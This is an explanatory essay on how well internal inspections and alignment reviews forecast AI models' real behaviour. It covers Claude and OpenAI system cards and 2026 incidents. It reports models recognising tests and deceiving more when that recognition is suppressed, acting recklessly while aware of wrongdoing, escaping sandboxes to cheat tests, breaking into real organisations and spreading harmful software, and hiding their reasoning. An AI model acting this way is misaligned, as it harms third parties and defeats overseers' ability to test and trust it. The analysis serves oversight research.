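Anthropic soon withheld full results from one set of tests on a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the passage from the model's card, which describes scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. The model had often written that the scenarios were tests, so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent what the model would do in a real emergency.

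For Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, the researchers looked for features that influenced particular actions. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods, lists examples such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". These features resemble motives more than a feature for fictional text does, but as with the maze agent's channels for cheese, finding them is not enough to predict what the model will pursue.

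Claude Opus 4.7 followed in April 2026. Fewer than 1 per cent of the conversations in its main behavioural audit mentioned testing, according to All Things How, a technology website. Yet when researchers suppressed the internal signs that it recognised a test, deceptive behaviour increased more than it had in earlier models. Anthropic released the model without fully resolving the question. It also gave a near-final draft of the review to Mythos Preview, which commented that the assessment was put together under time pressure.

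Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 are the same model with different safeguards. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that its internals indicated it was aware these actions were transgressive. A reviewer who saw only the actions might have attributed them to carelessness, which a developer would try to correct differently from knowing transgression.

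The same review measured internal signs that the model expected something to grade its work. These signs grew stronger during training and were weaker in conditions like those of ordinary use. This finding is useful because it identifies a difference between training and customer use, but it is not enough on its own to predict how the model will behave when the signs are weak.

Such reviews can also miss a lot. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic underestimated how often the model recognised tests. It also objects that the AI systems judging the model came largely from the same family, so they may have agreed only because they shared assumptions. It concludes that some of the verdicts were stated more confidently than the methods justified, but not that the model was unsafe.

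### How much the risk rating rested on internals

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates the danger from misaligned models based on eight main claims. One is that the models are unlikely to be very capable of covert action. Another is that a model is very unlikely to have a severe, hidden fault that affects its behaviour everywhere. Anthropic supports this claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and an alignment assessment, a review of a model's conduct and apparent motives.

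Evidence from internals seems to support the argument mainly through that last item. In the June card, the chapter on internals fills about 20 of the alignment assessment's roughly 120 pages. Page counts are a crude measure of importance, but the argument has so many supports that it does not depend on anyone having read a model's motives from its weights.

On 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low rather than very low", citing what models had done in recent incidents. The summary of the June card had already called the risk "low", so it is unclear how much the rating changed. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating at low and referred to the August report for the reasons. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, questioned the report's method but agreed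 that the risk was low, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

Anthropic presents the alignment argument in each new card as a set of changes to the previous one. In November it judged that Mythos 5.2 was better at covert action than earlier models. This weakened two of the supporting arguments, but the company held that its conclusions had more support than they needed. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees that the risk is still low, but worries that a developer who dismisses each small change could keep using an argument after it has stopped being credible. A developer could dismiss a worrying inspection result in the same way.

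### Claude models in other organisations' systems

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had entered the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity exercises. An outside company, Irregular, had built the exercises, in which a model had to find hidden information in a fictional network. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left them connected. BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor the affected organisations had noticed until Anthropic searched its records.

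The models behaved differently once they were connected. Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target, took several hundred rows of data from it, and never stopped on its own. The Decoder's *Anthropic follows OpenAI in admitting its Claude models reached out of test environments* reports that Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but in two of them decided that the company must be part of the exercise.

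Mythos 5 put harmful software on a public site, and 15 outside systems ran it. It had written in its reasoning that this would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution", but then wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation, partly because the calendar showed the year as 2026. The third model, an internal one about as capable as Mythos 5, also reached a real target but stopped when it recognised what the target was.

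Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records and missed some others that had internet access. While gathering material for METR in August, staff found a fourth incident, which occurred in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a wider search of about 481 million records. Software picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

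The early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally broken its intended target and tried eight times to abandon the task before it attacked an outside machine. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that the model considered in only 1 per cent of its reasoning passages that the machine might belong to an unrelated party. When Anthropic later questioned the model, the model answered 79 per cent of the time that the machine had been built for the exercise, and the rest of the time that it was a real machine included in the exercise. Anthropic was less concerned about this case than about the other three.

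In a separate incident, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a similar exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

In Anthropic's records, six of 141,006 runs reached out-of-bounds systems, or about one in 23,500. In the institute's test, about one in five did. The exercises and the mix of models differed, so the figures do not measure the same thing, but they show that a failure rate from one set of tests may be a poor predictor of the rate in the next.

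### What the reviews had forecast

Anthropic attributed the incidents to poor security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that earlier system cards had described both faults. If so, the reviews reported in those cards had correctly identified the kind of misconduct before the company knew about the incidents.

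Mythos 5 is the clearest case. Anthropic's June system card reported that the model sometimes acted recklessly in pursuit of a user's goal while its internals showed awareness of wrongdoing. In July, the company found a run in which the model had concluded that an action was wrong and then done it. At least one of the incidents found in July took place as early as April, so this run may have happened before the card was published. But Anthropic did not know about the run when it wrote the card, and the card's description fits it well.

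The description was still too general to be much use as a forecast. "Sometimes reckless" would be true of a model that misbehaved in one run in five and of one that misbehaved in one run in 23,500, but a developer would handle the two very differently. A developer also could not tell from the description which situations were dangerous. The incidents did not contradict a rating of "low", because that rating was about catastrophic harm.

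The reviewers of Opus 4.7 had not established why the model became more deceptive when it stopped recognising tests. That was a good reason to doubt its behaviour in real situations, and the model later kept attacking a company that it had recognised as real. But this incident only loosely matches the warning, because it involved persistence rather than deception.

The incidents also suggest that a model's belief that it is being tested can have the opposite effect from the one the reviews found. In the Sonnet 4.5 experiments, the model behaved better when it recognised a test, which raised the worry that it would behave worse in real use. In the hacking exercises, the belief that everything was a test seems to have made harm to real organisations more likely, probably because a hacking exercise rewards breaking in, whereas a test of honesty rewards restraint. A reviewer who had found a feature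 for "this is a test" and shown that it restrained the model could therefore have predicted the wrong effect. Some attention heads in the bracket models similarly changed their role on new inputs.

People disagree about the models' motives in the incidents. Anthropic told the US Congress in a letter that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals, but later withdrew from that position. Mowshowitz, in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, argues that a model fails as soon as it attacks something it should know is real, whether or not the attack succeeds. The institute's test supports his view, because nobody there had connected the model to the internet by mistake. The misconfiguration still matters for forecasting, because a review of the model alone could not have revealed that 141,006 runs had an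 internet connection even though their instructions said they did not.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's models escaped from a sandbox through a flaw that the company had not known about. They then broke into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and software. According to BTPM, OpenAI said the models were trying to cheat on the test and had correctly inferred that Hugging Face had the answers. Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own AI models.

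In this case the best warning came from earlier behaviour. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's models had regularly escaped from their sandboxes before, and people had repeatedly warned the company that something like this would happen. Anyone who knew that history could have predicted another escape without inspecting the models, but not where the models would go.

METR investigated afterwards and concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers. If the agents were after answers, a developer could make break-ins less likely by keeping answers off the internet, but agents trying to understand the scoring might still go after any system that seemed to contain information about it.

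Both accounts came after the attack, when investigators had a record of what the agents did. People with that record can still disagree about what the agents were trying to do, and reviewers have a much harder task before release, when they have only the model.

### Checks that changed a decision

Some checks changed what developers released. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own behavioural tests showed that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters. Anthropic released its June model in two forms because of the model's powerful capabilities. The general public received Fable 5, which has safeguards that block hazardous work in biology and cybersecurity, and only a small group of trusted partners received Mythos 5.

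Later in the year Anthropic postponed the start of training its next generation of models from November 2026 to January 2027. Its head, Dario Amodei, said the delay was a precaution and that no incident or well-founded concern had prompted it, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. The company planned to use the time to improve its security and its alignment standards. No developer in these cases said that a discovery inside a model was the deciding factor.

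The inspections can still be useful. Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.5 behaved less well once it stopped recognising tests, which showed that the tests could understate the danger and gave Anthropic a reason to make them more realistic. Better tests may then lead to a different decision about a later model, even if the announcement mentions the tests but not the inspection.

### Models that reveal less in words

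The tests may be getting harder to interpret. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the share in which each model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox:

| Model | Share of scenarios |
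|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

This looks like rapid improvement, but Mythos 5.2 was also the recent Claude model that most often said it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

As a rough estimate, suppose Mythos 5.2 would break out as often as Mythos 5 when it believed the situation was real, and never when it suspected a test. It would then have to suspect a test in about 92 per cent of the scenarios to lower the breakout rate from 39 to 3.1 per cent. If it suspected one in only half, the rate would be 19.5 per cent, so something else must also have improved. To apply this calculation, reviewers have to inspect the model's internals to find out how often it suspects a test without saying so.

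Written reasoning is also becoming a poorer guide to models' behaviour. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) notes that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning reveals less about its behaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. Investigators relied on written reasoning to explain how Mythos 5 had talked itself into publishing harmful software. If it had written down less, they might have seen that it published the software without learning how it reached that decision.

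This is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has changed its priorities. It used to focus on the long-term aim of fully understanding how networks work. By December 2026, according to Lindsey, it was putting more effort into detecting misconduct that a model does not put into words and finding the causes of past misconduct. The team also wants to anticipate how training will shape later models, but it has recently spent much of its effort investigating incidents.

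### A record that developers keep themselves

Most of this evidence comes from companies reporting on their own products. They choose which features to examine and which results to publish, and they have a commercial interest in how the public sees an incident. Anthropic's reversal over its letter to Congress shows that its first account may later change. Anthropic has also published findings that reflect badly on its models and agreed to let METR investigate the four incidents independently.

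There are also too few cases to measure how well inspection predicts behaviour. Anthropic searched for its incidents only after OpenAI disclosed one, and its first search missed the earliest one. Other companies may have similar records that nobody has searched. Even the search of 481 million records relied on Claude to judge the behaviour of Claude models, so it could have missed further cases if the models share a blind spot.

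Successes are even harder to count. If reviewers find a dangerous tendency during training and the developer removes it, no incident follows and the public may never hear of it. There would also be no incident if the model never had a dangerous tendency, or if it has one that nothing has triggered yet. To tell these cases apart, developers would have to write down specific forecasts before release, such as how often a model will exceed its authority in a given kind of task, and let outsiders compare them with what happens.
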